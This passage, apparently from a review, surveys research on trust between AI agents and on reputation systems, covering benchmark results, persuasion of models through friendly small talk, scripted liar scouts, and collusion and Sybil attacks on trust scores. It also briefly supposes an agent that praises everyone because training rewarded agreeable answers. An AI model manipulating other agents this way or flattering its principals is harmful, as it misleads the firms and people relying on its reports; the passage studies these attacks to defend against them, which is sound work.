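Models can also respond to evidence in the right direction and still choose badly. In a scenario about contracts, the best choice was a basic contract after the partner had succeeded and a performance-based one after it had failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Sonnet 5 chose the performance-based contract after a success and an even more expensive guarantee after a failure. Telling models the exact probabilities didn't reliably solve the problem. Chu and Huang tried this in 24 scenarios, and Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones.

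These are the most recent models in the studies discussed here, and Sol's near-perfect result suggests that poor decisions about trust aren't inherent to language models. But the partners in the benchmark were sets of stated rules instead of live agents, and the prompts supplied the failure rates. An agent on a real marketplace would first have to estimate those rates, and a wrong estimate could lead to a poor decision even if the agent's reasoning were perfect.

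### How trust forms, breaks and recovers

An agent that trusts a teammate should be less willing to pay to check its work. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust this way in a game where four agents each solve one puzzle, and the four answers together form a password. In every round, an agent can submit a password, pass, or spend one of its four coins to check a teammate's puzzle. The team escapes if somebody submits the right password, but a wrong password kills the agent that submits it. If nobody submits one, the game eliminates an agent at random.

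Three of the agents were copies of the model under test. Chen scripted the fourth, agent D, to give right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule. Some models are more cautious than others, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game, counting only games in which D was right.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 | Checks aimed at D: no memory | Checks aimed at D: after the failure |
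|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

When D was reliable, the first four models checked roughly 60% to 85% less than the same models without memory. GPT-5.4-mini checked a little less, though the paper is inconsistent about whether that drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

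It is less clear whom the models had come to trust. Without memory, GPT-5.1 directed only 7% of its checks at D, so nearly all the checks it later dropped must have been on copies of itself. The fall in checking therefore reflects trust in a team that keeps succeeding more than trust in D. But D's record still mattered. After D failed once, in the first game, three of the four models went on checking more than they did when D was always right. Sonnet 4.6 checked about as much either way (2.19 checks after the failure and 2.20 without it).

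To see how established trust breaks, Chen had D answer correctly for three games and then fail in games four and five. Under this schedule, Opus 4.6 made 2.51 checks per game, nearly twice as many as with a reliable D, and Sonnet 4.6 made 2.87. After D's single early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly checked D, but the two Claude models spread their checks over the whole team. In a company, if agents responded as the Claude models did, one faulty agent would increase the effort of working with all the others.

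Checking declined again as D kept giving right answers, but more slowly than when D had a clean record. Chen concludes that failures close together do more lasting damage than failures far apart. When D failed in games one and two, Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at D, compared with 24% when D failed in games one and five. For Opus 4.6 the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks was almost the same in both cases, so the timing affected whom the models checked, not how much. But Opus 4.6 aimed only 27% of its checks at D after failures in games four and five, which were just as close together, so how early the failures came may have mattered more than how close together they were.

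D's beta score after eleven games with two failures is 10/13, or 0.77, whenever the failures occurred. If evidence loses a tenth of its weight with each game, the score is 0.80 when the failures were in games one and two and 0.77 when they were in games four and five. An agent that followed this discounted score would be more suspicious of D after the later failures. No single rule for updating trust describes all these models. In the last three games, GPT-5.1 aimed 82% of its checks at D after the early failures and 92% after the later ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 21% and 43%. Both fit the discounted score. Opus 4.6 did the opposite, with 55% and 39%, as if D's good start still counted in its favour.

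Chen ran each failure schedule only ten times per model and the reliable schedule five times, so the differences between models are tentative. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

Agents can also come to trust each other without any record of work. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025), Buyl, Fettach and colleagues had two copies of one model talk to each other and tested whether the first came to trust the second. They tried three ways to build trust: having the agents make small talk for three exchanges, inserting a prewritten friendly conversation, and changing the first agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) to describe an existing relationship, such as a long collaboration. They tried the third method both with and without small talk afterwards.

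The second agent then argued against the first agent's view on a contentious yes-or-no question or on which of two politicians had done more good. The researchers used the same argument for a given question regardless of what had come before it. All the ways of building trust made the agents significantly easier to persuade. On the yes-or-no questions, small talk, which had nothing to do with the topic, raised the share of changed answers by 16 to 18 percentage points on average across the models. Small talk combined with a new system prompt raised it by 17 to 25 points. Only telling an agent that it was talking to another AI had almost no effect.

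In this study, a few friendly messages were enough to gain trust, whereas D had to earn it through its answers. This is a problem for an agent in a negotiation, because its counterparty can produce friendly messages with almost no effort. The study used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have replaced, so the effect may be larger or smaller today.

### Does more suspicion help?

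Chen's results show how making agents suspicious of everybody, to protect them from charm, can fail. Over all the schedules in which D failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.61 checks per game, three times as many as GPT-5.1, but its survival rate was 43.8%, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5.1. When its agents died, the cause in 99% of cases was that nobody had submitted a password. However, the game is designed to penalize hesitation, and a weaker model might both check too much and play badly for other reasons.

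Checking less wasn't always better either. When D was reliable, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept an average of 3.79 coins per game, almost as many as the best model. When D failed twice, either early on or far apart, Gemini kept fewer than two. Sonnet 4.6 averaged only 3.08 with a reliable D but never fell below 2.40. A firm choosing between these models would therefore need to know how often its agents' partners fail.

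Anthropic tested whether its models could detect a liar. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to a policy of ignoring the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it.

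An agent does badly in the liar test if it trusts too much, but in Anthropic's other test it can also do badly by trusting too little. Groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring or buying property. The facts all four knew supported the wrong option, while the facts supporting the right one were spread among individual members. To succeed, members had to recognise that their own information was important, and the others had to believe them.

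In 400 runs per model, the majority of a Mythos 5 group chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could understand the evidence once they had it. The group members either didn't mention their facts or gave way to the majority.

Anthropic argues that turning one dial for scepticism up or down would fix one of these failures and worsen the other. It reports no run in which it actually made the agents more sceptical, but a small calculation supports the argument. Suppose the shared facts favour option A by three to one, and one member reports a fact that would favour option B by nine to one if the report is reliable. An agent that fully trusts its colleague puts the odds at nine to three in favour of B. Now suppose it thinks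 the report is reliable only with probability t, and that an unreliable report tells it nothing. If a reliable report has a 90% chance of appearing when B is right and a 10% chance when A is right, and an unreliable one has a 50% chance either way, the odds in favour of B are

$$\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{0.9\,t+0.5\,(1-t)}{0.1\,t+0.5\,(1-t)}$$

These odds favour B only if t is above 0.625. An agent that trusts every colleague at 0.5 will therefore vote for the wrong option, even if the dissenter is honest. The same level of trust would be sensible for a scout that has contradicted the others several times. The agent needs a separate t for each source, and for each kind of claim if the source's reliability varies.

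Mythos 5 did best in both tests, so a model can get better at detecting lies without starting to ignore dissent. But each group consisted of copies of the same model, and shared habits may have made agreement easier. Anthropic concludes that all the models understand in the abstract that sources have motives and a consensus can be wrong, but don't act on this unless prompted. This resembles Grok's behaviour in the negotiations, where instructions helped more than better trust scores did. It also suggests that an operator should tell an agent what to do with a doubtful source, since a general warning to be careful may only make the agent check more.

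### Do the measures capture one thing?

Buyl and colleagues also measured trust with a survey and a set of investment games. Psychologists use the 18-question survey to study trust between romantic partners. It asks how dependable and predictable the partner is and how much faith the respondent has in them. In the games, an agent with a budget of $10, $1,000 or $100,000 can give money to its partner. The money then grows, and the partner may or may not return some of it. Without any trust-building, the models generally invested a smaller share when more money was at stake. At higher stakes, most ways of building trust made DeepSeek-V3 invest even less.

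The researchers tried 24 variants of their trust-building methods, ranked the variants on each measure, and calculated the correlations between the rankings. The ranges in the table cover the individual scales, budgets and sets of questions.

| | Survey | Investment | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.34 to 0.64 | −0.54 to −0.04 | −0.34 to 0.13 |
| Investment | | 0.18 to 0.52 | −0.26 to −0.04 |
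| Persuasion | | | 0.88 |

Measures of the same kind agreed with each other, but measures of different kinds had correlations close to zero or clearly negative. A method of building trust can therefore raise one kind of trust and leave another unchanged or lower it. The correlations compare these methods, averaged over three models, so they don't show that an agent with a high survey score invests less than other agents. Some scores were also close to the maximum before any trust-building and had little room to rise.

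The measures probably give different results because they capture different things. An agent has nothing at stake when it answers a survey, and its answers may reflect politeness towards whoever is asking, so they are closer to sentiment than to trust. An investment depends on whether the agent expects its partner to share the proceeds, although a generous agent might hand over money without expecting any back. An agent may change its answer because it thinks its partner is right or because it finds disagreement awkward. Chen's paid checks measure confidence in a teammate's work.

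Results from people don't settle which measure of trust to use for a model. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) used a trust game to estimate how trustworthy models expect others to be before they have any evidence. It found that the expectations of GPT-4.1, an older model, were close to people's. Such an estimate could be a better starting value than the beta score's 0.5 for predicting how such a model invests, but it wouldn't necessarily predict whether the model accepts a false answer.

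A firm should therefore test its agents on the kind of decision it is worried about. In Buyl and colleagues' study, a system prompt describing a mentoring relationship lowered the agents' ratings of their partner's dependability by 8.3 points and left the other survey scores almost unchanged. But the same prompt raised by 20 points the share of yes-or-no answers that the partner could change, so anyone who relied on the survey would have wrongly thought the prompt harmless.

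## Passing trust and distrust along a chain

An agent often has to deal with another that it has never tested but that someone else knows. Suppose the furniture maker's agent, A, is considering a carrier, C, for the first time. B, a timber merchant's agent, has used C for months and recommends it. Many reputation systems treat trust as *transitive*, like "taller than". They assume that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A should trust C, at least to some degree.

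### Good workers and good judges

In *The Thirteenth International Workshop on Trust in Agent Societies* (AAMAS, 2010), Falcone and Castelfranchi object that such reasoning overlooks the task for which each agent trusts the next. A patient may trust her doctor with her health, but if she thinks garages regularly swindle the doctor, she has no reason to take her car to a mechanic the doctor trusts. The inference seems more plausible when both tasks are the same. Someone who organises conferences well can probably recognise another good organiser, but this still assumes that people who are good at a task are also good at judging how well others do it.

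A therefore needs two records on B, one of its work and one of its recommendations. In the same AAMAS volume, Gorner and Cohen describe a method by Zhang for scoring recommenders. A counts how often its ratings agree with B's on carriers both have rated. If they agree on 7 carriers out of 8, B's score as an adviser is (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.8, by the same formula as the beta reputation score. Ratings made at about the same time count for more, since a carrier may change between one rating and the other.

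Eight shared carriers are too few for a reliable estimate. To be 95% confident of an error no larger than 0.2, the method asks for about 46 shared ratings. Until A has that many, it fills the gap with a public score, which measures how often B agrees with the majority of all raters. If B's public score is 0.95, its overall score is

$$\frac{8}{46}\times 0.8+\frac{38}{46}\times 0.95\approx 0.92$$

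So most of B's score comes from the majority at the start. This is reasonable if the other raters are independent and want the same things from a carrier as A does, but risky otherwise.

### Discounting a recommendation

Once A has an opinion of B as a judge, it can use that opinion to weaken, or *discount*, what B reports. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, do this with subjective logic's belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. A accepts B's belief and disbelief in C only to the extent that it believes in B. Everything else becomes uncertainty:

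$$b=b_{AB}\,b_{BC}\qquad d=b_{AB}\,d_{BC}\qquad u=d_{AB}+u_{AB}+b_{AB}\,u_{BC}$$

Suppose eight of B's earlier recommendations turned out right and two wrong, so A's opinion of B is (0.67, 0.17, 0.17). B has had 18 good dealings with C and no bad ones, so its opinion of C is (0.9, 0, 0.1). A's derived opinion of C is then (0.6, 0, 0.4). Counting half of the uncertainty as success, C scores 0.8 with A, compared with 0.95 with B. B's 18 good dealings with C therefore give A the same opinion of C that three good dealings of its own would.

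The loss grows with each extra link. In the table, every recommender has the same record as B, and the last recommender is the one who had the 18 good dealings with C.

| Recommenders between A and C | Belief | Uncertainty | Score | Equivalent good dealings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 18 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
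| 5 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.3 |

As the chain gets longer, A's score for C approaches 0.5, the score of a stranger. It should, because a long chain should leave A ignorant of C. If A had multiplied the scores along the chain, five recommenders would have brought C's score down to 0.23, as though A had evidence against C.

Discounting also limits what a recommendation can justify. Even if B were certain of C, A's score for C could not exceed 0.83. That is well above the 0.20 threshold for the furniture maker's spare packaging but below the 0.95 threshold for the trade-fair stand.

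Jøsang, Marsh and Pope multiply uncertainty by a base rate, the proportion of agents expected to do well before there is any evidence about a particular one, instead of counting it as half a success. If 80% of carriers in a marketplace are reliable, A's opinion of C, with belief 0.6 and uncertainty 0.4, gives a score of 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.92. As the chain grows longer, the score approaches 0.8. The choice of base rate therefore matters most when A has little evidence.

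### Ignoring a source or believing the opposite

Under this rule, A's disbelief in B only adds to its uncertainty about C. Jøsang and colleagues also give a rule for a source that deserves contradiction. If A disbelieves B, B's praise becomes evidence against C and its criticism becomes evidence in C's favour:

$$b=b_{AB}b_{BC}+d_{AB}d_{BC}\qquad d=b_{AB}d_{BC}+d_{AB}b_{BC}\qquad u=u_{AB}+(b_{AB}+d_{AB})u_{BC}$$

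Suppose B's record as a judge is reversed to two right recommendations and eight wrong ones, and B praises C as before. If A ignores sources it disbelieves, its opinion of C is (0.15, 0, 0.85), with a score of 0.58. If A believes the opposite of what they say, its opinion is (0.15, 0.6, 0.25), with a score of 0.28. A would give C the packaging under either rule, but would give it a job with a threshold of 0.5 only under the first.

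The right rule depends on why B was wrong. Falcone and Castelfranchi criticise a reading from Jøsang's work in which disbelieving a recommender means believing that it consistently says the opposite of its real opinion. They point out that a recommender can be sincere but unable to judge. If so, neither its opinion nor the opposite of that opinion is a reliable guide.

A could work out how to interpret B's praise of C by comparing how often B praises good carriers with how often it praises bad ones. If B praises 90% of both, its praise carries no information and A should ignore it. If B praises 20% of good carriers and 80% of bad ones, A should divide the odds that C is good by four when B praises C. B might praise bad carriers more often because it confuses two columns in a database, or to send its rivals to bad carriers.

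A should treat these causes differently. A database error will probably continue until somebody fixes it. But if a saboteur notices that A does the opposite of what it says, it can start telling the truth, and A will then reject the good carriers. Believing the opposite is safest when B's errors are mechanical or B doesn't know how A uses its reports. When B may be adapting to A, A can ignore its reports, which loses some information but prevents B from influencing the decision.

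### Predicting who trusts whom

These rules follow one chain at a time, but in a large network thousands of chains may connect A and C. There are also other ways to infer trust besides following recommendations. Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004) tested several of these methods in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* on Epinions, a website where people reviewed products and marked other reviewers as trusted or distrusted.

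They put all the stated trust into a matrix M, whose entry in row i and column j is 1 if user i trusts user j and 0 otherwise. For ordinary recommendations, they multiply M by itself, which gives, for each pair of users, the number of people the first user trusts who trust the second. Three other kinds of inference come from multiplying M by matrices that involve Mᵀ, which is M with its rows and columns exchanged.

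| Kind | Multiply M by | What is known | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct propagation | M | A trusts B; B trusts C | A trusts C |
| Co-citation | MᵀM | A and B both trust E; B also trusts C | A trusts C |
| Transpose trust | Mᵀ | A trusts B; C trusts B | A trusts C |
| Trust coupling | MMᵀ | A trusts B; B and C both trust E | A trusts C |

Co-citation treats A and B's shared trust in E as a sign that they look for similar things, whether or not A trusts B. Guha and colleagues also combined all four kinds, with weights of 0.4 for direct propagation, 0.4 for co-citation and 0.1 for each of the others. Repeating the multiplication extends the inference over more steps.

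They then compared three treatments of distrust. The first left it out. The second, *one-step distrust*, let trust travel any number of steps but allowed distrust only at the last, so A would believe a trusted source's warning about C but would draw no conclusions from the views of anyone it distrusted. The third entered distrust as −1 and multiplied it along the chain like trust.

The data contained 131,829 users and 841,372 links, about 85% of them links of trust. For each test, the researchers hid one link and predicted its sign from the rest. They tried 81 combinations of methods on 3,250 hidden links. Always guessing "trust" gave an error of about 15%, so they also measured the error on a balanced set of 996 links, where the same guess would be wrong half the time. These are the errors when all four kinds of inference were combined:

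| Treatment of distrust | After 20 steps: all links | After 20 steps: balanced set | Short chains favoured: all links | Short chains favoured: balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 7.7% | 18.0% | 7.8% | 15.9% |
| One step | 6.4% | 14.7% | 9.2% | 19.0% |
| Multiplied | 7.9% | 18.0% | 7.4% | 16.2% |

Guha and colleagues got their best result from one-step distrust, using only the outcome of the twentieth step. With that approach, one-step distrust won in all nine variants they tried. When they instead added up the results of all the steps and gave short chains more weight, the ranking depended on the other settings.

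Multiplication did worst when the researchers used only direct propagation. In one variant its error was 36.5%, more than twice that of always guessing "trust", while one-step distrust had an error of 11.9%. This is partly because multiplying two negatives gives a positive, so if A distrusts B and B distrusts C, A ends up trusting C. That makes sense if B's values are the opposite of A's, but if B is just a poor judge, B's distrust gives A no reason to trust C. Loops are also a problem. If A trusts B, B trusts C and C distrusts A, following the loop leads A to distrust itself, and with enough repetition such results can outweigh the opinions A originally stated.

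Guha and colleagues suggest an additive version for cases in which an agent is distrusted for its poor judgement. It replaces 1 with e (about 2.72) and −1 with 1/e (about 0.37) before multiplying. Two links of trust then give 7.39, one link of each gives 1, and two links of distrust give 0.14, so an agent distrusted by a distrusted agent gets the lowest score. Neither version can be right for every pair, because a single number for distrust doesn't record the reason for it. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach to Propagating Distrust*, also note that the spread of distrust has been hard to model in a logically consistent way.

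Other choices mattered as much as distrust. Co-citation alone was slightly better than direct propagation alone in the best setting, with errors of 6.6% and 6.7%, which surprised the researchers. The rule for converting a numerical result into "trust" or "distrust" had a larger effect. With a single cut-off for the whole network, the best method's error was 9.6%. It fell to 6.4% when the researchers ranked C among the users A had already judged and gave C the majority label of its nearest neighbours in that ranking.

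The 6.4% error is how often the method wrongly predicted whether one user would say that they trusted another, counting only pairs in which the first user had an opinion of the second. It doesn't measure how well the method identified reliable people. Predicting opinions is enough for a review site, which needs to show people reviews they will like, but a firm hiring a carrier needs to know whether the load will arrive.

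### EigenTrust

Guha and colleagues make a separate prediction for each pair. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, instead give each member of a network one score that everyone can use. They designed the method for file sharing, where malicious members answer requests with fake files.

Each member i counts its good downloads from member j and subtracts the bad ones. It sets negative results to zero, then divides each result by the total for all members so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. The resulting value, cᵢⱼ, is the share of i's trust that goes to j. To form a wider view, i asks the members it trusts for their shares and weights the answers by its trust in them. It then asks those members' acquaintances, and so on. After enough rounds, every member arrives at the same list of scores, provided the network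 is sufficiently connected.

The scores also describe a random walk through the network. A walker starts at a random member and repeatedly moves to another. The chance of moving to a given member is the share of trust the current member gives it, and a member's score is the proportion of time the walker spends there. Colluders can defeat this method. Suppose A gives all its trust to B, while B gives 90% to A and, after one lucky download, 10% to X. X and its accomplice Y give all their trust to each other. The walker eventually moves from B to X and can then only move between X and Y, so they end up with all the trust in the network.

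EigenTrust prevents this by sending the walker back to a trusted starting point with probability a at every step:

$$t^{(k+1)}=(1-a)\,C^{\mathsf T}t^{(k)}+a\,p$$

Here t is the list of scores, C contains the shares of trust, and p sets where the walker restarts. If a is 0.2 and A is the starting point, the scores settle at 0.47 for A, 0.38 for B, 0.08 for X and 0.07 for Y. The colluders' joint share falls from 100% to 15%. If X is the starting point instead, X and Y again hold 100% of the trust. Kamvar and colleagues therefore call the starting members essential and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers.

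One simulation had a network of 63 honest members, three of them trusted starting points, plus malicious members that always supplied fake files. Even when malicious members made up 70% of the network, only about 10% of downloads were fake. Honest members' mistakes alone would have made about 5% of downloads fake.

But EigenTrust relies on the assumption that members who supply genuine files are also likely to give honest ratings, which is the step that Falcone and Castelfranchi question. Kamvar and colleagues recognise that an attacker could exploit this by dividing its agents into two groups. The first supplies only genuine files and uses the reputation it earns to recommend the second, which supplies only fakes. In an agent marketplace, the first group could run a good courier service while recommending agents that cheat.

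The scores also treat a member with a terrible record like a stranger, because negative results are set to zero. And because each member's shares always add up to 1, a member that has met only mediocre partners gives out as much trust as one that has met excellent ones. A high score therefore means only that a member is better than the others, and it may still not be good enough for a trade-fair stand.

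### Reliable for whom?

A single score for everyone is even harder to defend when agents have different principals. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that an agent's ability usually stays the same from one customer to the next, but its willingness can depend on the relationship. If C gives B's timber priority because B's firm is its biggest client, B can truthfully report that C has never been late, but C may still deliver A's sofas late. A learned agent's prompt could contain a list of preferred customers that neither A nor B would see.

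Whether C's willingness to serve B extends to A depends on C's motive. A carrier that works for money will probably serve another customer who pays the same, and a charity that helps anyone in need will help the next person too, but a favour done for a friend doesn't show willingness to help a stranger. Contracts can therefore also make B's experience more useful to A. If C pays every customer the same fine for lateness, A can learn much more from B's experience under that contract than from B's experience as a friend of the firm.

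Falcone and Castelfranchi add that B's trust may itself have improved C's work, by making C more committed or more careful. B can also improve the result by giving C only part of a job and correcting C's mistakes. A customer that couldn't make the same corrections would get worse results from C.

The agents may also need different levels of trust. B may rely on C because little harm is done if a few planks arrive late. B then says "I trust C" to mean that C passes a threshold of, say, 0.2, while A needs 0.95. A should ask for C's record (how many jobs, of what size, on what terms and for whom) instead of asking whether B trusts C.

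### When the same score means different things

Even an honest record needs interpreting. *A Formalization of Trust Alignment*, by Koster, Sabater-Mir and Schorlemmer, gives the example of Alice, who wants a keynote speaker for a conference. Bob tells her Dave is trustworthy, but Bob knows Dave only from playing racquetball, and Alice judges speakers by their academic work. A common format for scores wouldn't help, because Alice and Bob would still base their scores on different evidence.

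Their solution starts from events that both agents have observed. Bob sends Alice his verdict on somebody, together with a description of the events behind it. Alice looks up the same events, works out what her own verdict would be and records how the two correspond. After comparing verdicts on several people, she generalises to a rule. In the example, she learns to read "trustworthy" as "not trustworthy" when Bob's verdict is based on a racquetball match, but not when he is recommending a co-author.

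This rule shows the risk of learning from a single case. Playing racquetball well isn't evidence that someone will give a bad speech. Alice's "not trustworthy" seems to mean only that she lacks a reason for trust, but if her software stores it as distrust, she will treat Bob's friends worse than complete strangers.

For the furniture maker, A and B could compare ratings of deliveries that both of them saw. Suppose B called 16 deliveries good, and A, which cares about the hour as well as the day, agreed on only 9 of them. The next time B calls a carrier good, the probability that a delivery will be good by A's standard is about (9 + 1)/(16 + 2), or 0.56. B hasn't lied or made a mistake, so A has no cause to distrust it. Language models should make the exchange easier, since they can describe an event in ordinary words without a shared database format. However, two agents from unconnected firms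 may have no events in common, and the details they exchange could reveal confidential business. Koster and colleagues also leave untruthful recommenders out of their method.

### Recommenders with a stake in the answer

In the delivery example, the seller's agent might vouch for the carrier's agent to the buyer's agent, and the recommendation could be true but still mislead the buyer. The seller gains from a deal on either schedule, but the buyer gains only from a deal on its own schedule. The carrier may be willing to oblige the seller, who is a regular customer, but not the buyer. And by "reliable" the seller may mean that the carrier collects goods from the factory on time, which is weak evidence of when they will arrive.

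The seller also has a reason to praise any carrier that makes a deal possible. Suppose its agent would praise 98% of reliable carriers and 80% of unreliable ones. If the buyer starts with even odds, praise raises the probability that the carrier is reliable only to 55%. Criticism would lower it to 9%, because the agent rarely speaks against its own interest. The buyer should therefore give the agent's criticism much more weight than its praise, which a single level of trust in the agent doesn't allow.

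A simple count of successful recommendations would not show how little the seller's agent helps the buyer. If 80% of all carriers are reliable, then 83% of the carriers the agent praises will be reliable. The agent would have an excellent record, although its praise raises the buyer's chance of getting a reliable carrier by only three percentage points. To find out whether a recommender is informative, the buyer has to know how often it praises bad carriers, or compare its success rate with that of choosing at random.

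An agent can also have a stake that its principal doesn't share. It might recommend everybody because its training rewarded agreeable answers, even if its firm gains nothing. The buyer would see the same pattern of praise as when the firm has a stake, but paying the firm to be candid wouldn't remove it.

### One source counted several times

An agent can rely less on any one recommender by asking several, but their answers may come from the same source. Jøsang and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her friends whether tomorrow will be sunny. If they all saw the same weather forecast, asking one of them would have been enough.

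Subjective logic adds up the good and bad dealings reported by independent sources, and averages the reports of sources that observed the same events. Suppose three agents each report seven good dealings with C and no bad ones. If these are 21 different dealings, C's score is 22/23, or 0.957, which is high enough for C to carry the trade-fair stand. If all three agents copied one entry in a marketplace's database, there are only seven dealings, and the score is 0.889. If the evidence partly overlaps, A can average the shared part and add the rest, but it has to know how large the overlap is. Copies of one model may also misread separate records in the same way.

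A link shared by two chains causes double counting that is harder to notice. *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Authentication Chains* (2017) points out that discounting two opinions separately and then combining them gives a different result from combining them first. Suppose B tells A about two agents that both vouch for C, and B counts each one's word as three good dealings with C. B should add these to get six and pass on an opinion of (0.75, 0, 0.25), which A discounts to (0.5, 0, 0.5), for a score of 0.75. If A instead treats them as two separate chains, it counts its trust in B twice and gets 0.79.

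With two chains the difference is small. With a hundred chains, all through B, treating them as separate would give C a score of 0.99, while the correct order gives 0.83. The correct score is lower because A relies on B alone for evidence that the witnesses exist, however many B reports.

### Invented witnesses

An attacker can exploit this mistake by creating the witnesses itself, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. Agents are easy to copy, so a dishonest carrier could set up a thousand customers that all praise it. The public score in Zhang's method would be particularly easy to distort because the fake customers could form the majority. They would make the carrier look good and make honest advisers who disagree look unreliable.

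EigenTrust limits the damage invented members can do because they receive trust only through links from real ones. In the secure version, several members calculate each trust score and settle differences by majority vote, but a group controlling more than 40% of the network could influence the result. Kamvar and colleagues think a conspiracy that large is unlikely unless one attacker has invented most of its members, and they suggest making it harder to join the network to prevent this.

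Other defences examine the shape of the network. Zhong and Sastry (2017), in *Systems Applications of Social Networks*, survey systems that use social links in this way. SybilGuard, for example, checks suspicious users with random walks through a network of declared friends. Fake identities can link to one another freely, but each link to an honest user requires that user's consent, so few links should connect the fake identities to honest users. Another system they describe looks for spammers by checking whether a sender's correspondents also write to each other, as most people's contacts do, unlike a spammer's.

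Both ideas assume that agents form relationships as people do. An honest booking agent with hundreds of unrelated customers would look much like a spammer, and an assistant that accepts every request to connect would give fake agents all the links they need. Records of paid work may be a better basis for links than declared friendships. Zhong and Sastry report that people interact with far fewer others than they list as friends, and an attacker that has to pay real firms for each link can't afford many. The attacker can still move money among its own agents, so those payments shouldn't count as links to the honest part of the network.

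## Friends of friends and enemies of enemies

When Guha and colleagues multiplied distrust along a chain of reviewers, two links of distrust produced trust, and in some settings the predictions became much worse. An older theory from social psychology holds that an enemy's enemy does tend to become a friend, but it concerns whether agents are for or against each other, not how well they do a job. If the theory is right, an agent could guess whether a stranger is likely to be for or against it from the stranger's relations with others, which would be useful in a marketplace where most agents have never met.

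### Heider's rules

In 1946, Fritz Heider proposed that people come to like somebody who shares their attitude towards a third party, and to dislike somebody who doesn't. Vaccario, Górski and colleagues (2026), in *Structural balance in complex networks*, review the research that grew out of this idea, which now covers classrooms, websites, alliances between states and financial markets. The idea comes down to four rules, with a plus for friends and a minus for enemies:

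| A and B | B and C | Expected for A and C | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | A friend's friend is a friend |
| + | − | − | A friend's enemy is an enemy |
| − | + | − | An enemy's friend is an enemy |
| − | − | + | An enemy's enemy is a friend |

The expected sign is the product of the other two. A triangle is therefore *balanced* if the product of its three signs is positive, meaning that either none or two of them are negative.

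*Analysis of a Continuous-time Model of Structural Balance* (Marvel, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2010) explains why the other triangles might not last. Suppose Anna is friends with Bill and Carl, who dislike each other. Bill and Carl may each urge her to drop the other, or she may try to reconcile them, and any of these would balance the triangle if it worked. If all three are rivals, two of them have a reason to join forces against the third. In the delivery example, the seller is in Anna's position because it shares interests with both the buyer and the carrier, who are rivals over the schedule.

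A plus sign can stand for friendship, trust, agreement or alliance, depending on the study. Software agents can have one of these without the others. For example, an agent may trust a rival's agent that reliably delivers under a contract, though the two are not allies. A network that mixes these meanings could break the rules without any tension between the agents.

### One camp, two camps or several

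If every pair in a group is either friends or enemies and every triangle is balanced, the whole group is either one camp of friends or two hostile camps. Cartwright and Harary proved this theorem by expressing Heider's idea in terms of graphs.

The proof starts with any agent, A. A and its friends form one camp, and A's enemies form the other. The signs in a balanced triangle multiply to plus, so two friends of A must be friends with each other, two enemies of A must also be friends, and a friend and an enemy of A must be enemies. Every two agents are therefore friends if they share a camp and enemies if they don't. If A has no enemies, there is only one camp. Conversely, two hostile camps contain only balanced triangles, because any three agents are either all in one camp or split two to one.

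Very few of the possible patterns of signs in a large group are balanced. Ten agents have 45 links, which allow about 35 trillion patterns, and only 512 of those are balanced. A balanced group can still be in conflict, since two camps at war with each other satisfy the theorem.

When some pairs of agents have no relation, checking triangles isn't enough. Every closed loop, however long, must have an even number of hostile relations. If it does, the missing relations can be filled in as friendly or hostile so that the agents form one or two camps.

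Davis proposed a weaker version, *weak balance*, which drops the rule that an enemy's enemy is a friend. It forbids only loops with exactly one minus, so three agents can all be enemies. Since a friend's friend must still be a friend, agents form any number of groups of friends, and in a complete network all agents from different groups are enemies. This version fits the three coding agents that Anthropic assigned to rewrite one backend in three different languages. Under the stricter theory, two of them should have joined forces against the third, but an alliance would have left at least one of the two without the language its instructions required.

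### How attitudes might settle into camps

The theorem describes a settled network but not how a network gets there. Kułakowski, Gawroński and Gronek proposed a simple model in which attitudes change continuously, and Marvel and colleagues solved it. Let X be a table of numbers whose entry for agents i and j is positive if they are friendly and negative if they are hostile. The table changes according to

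$$\frac{dX}{dt}=X^2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{dx_{ij}}{dt}=\sum_k x_{ik}\,x_{kj}$$

Each third party k affects the relation between i and j according to Heider's rules. If i and j feel the same way about k, the product of their attitudes toward k is positive and they become friendlier. If they disagree about k, they become more hostile.

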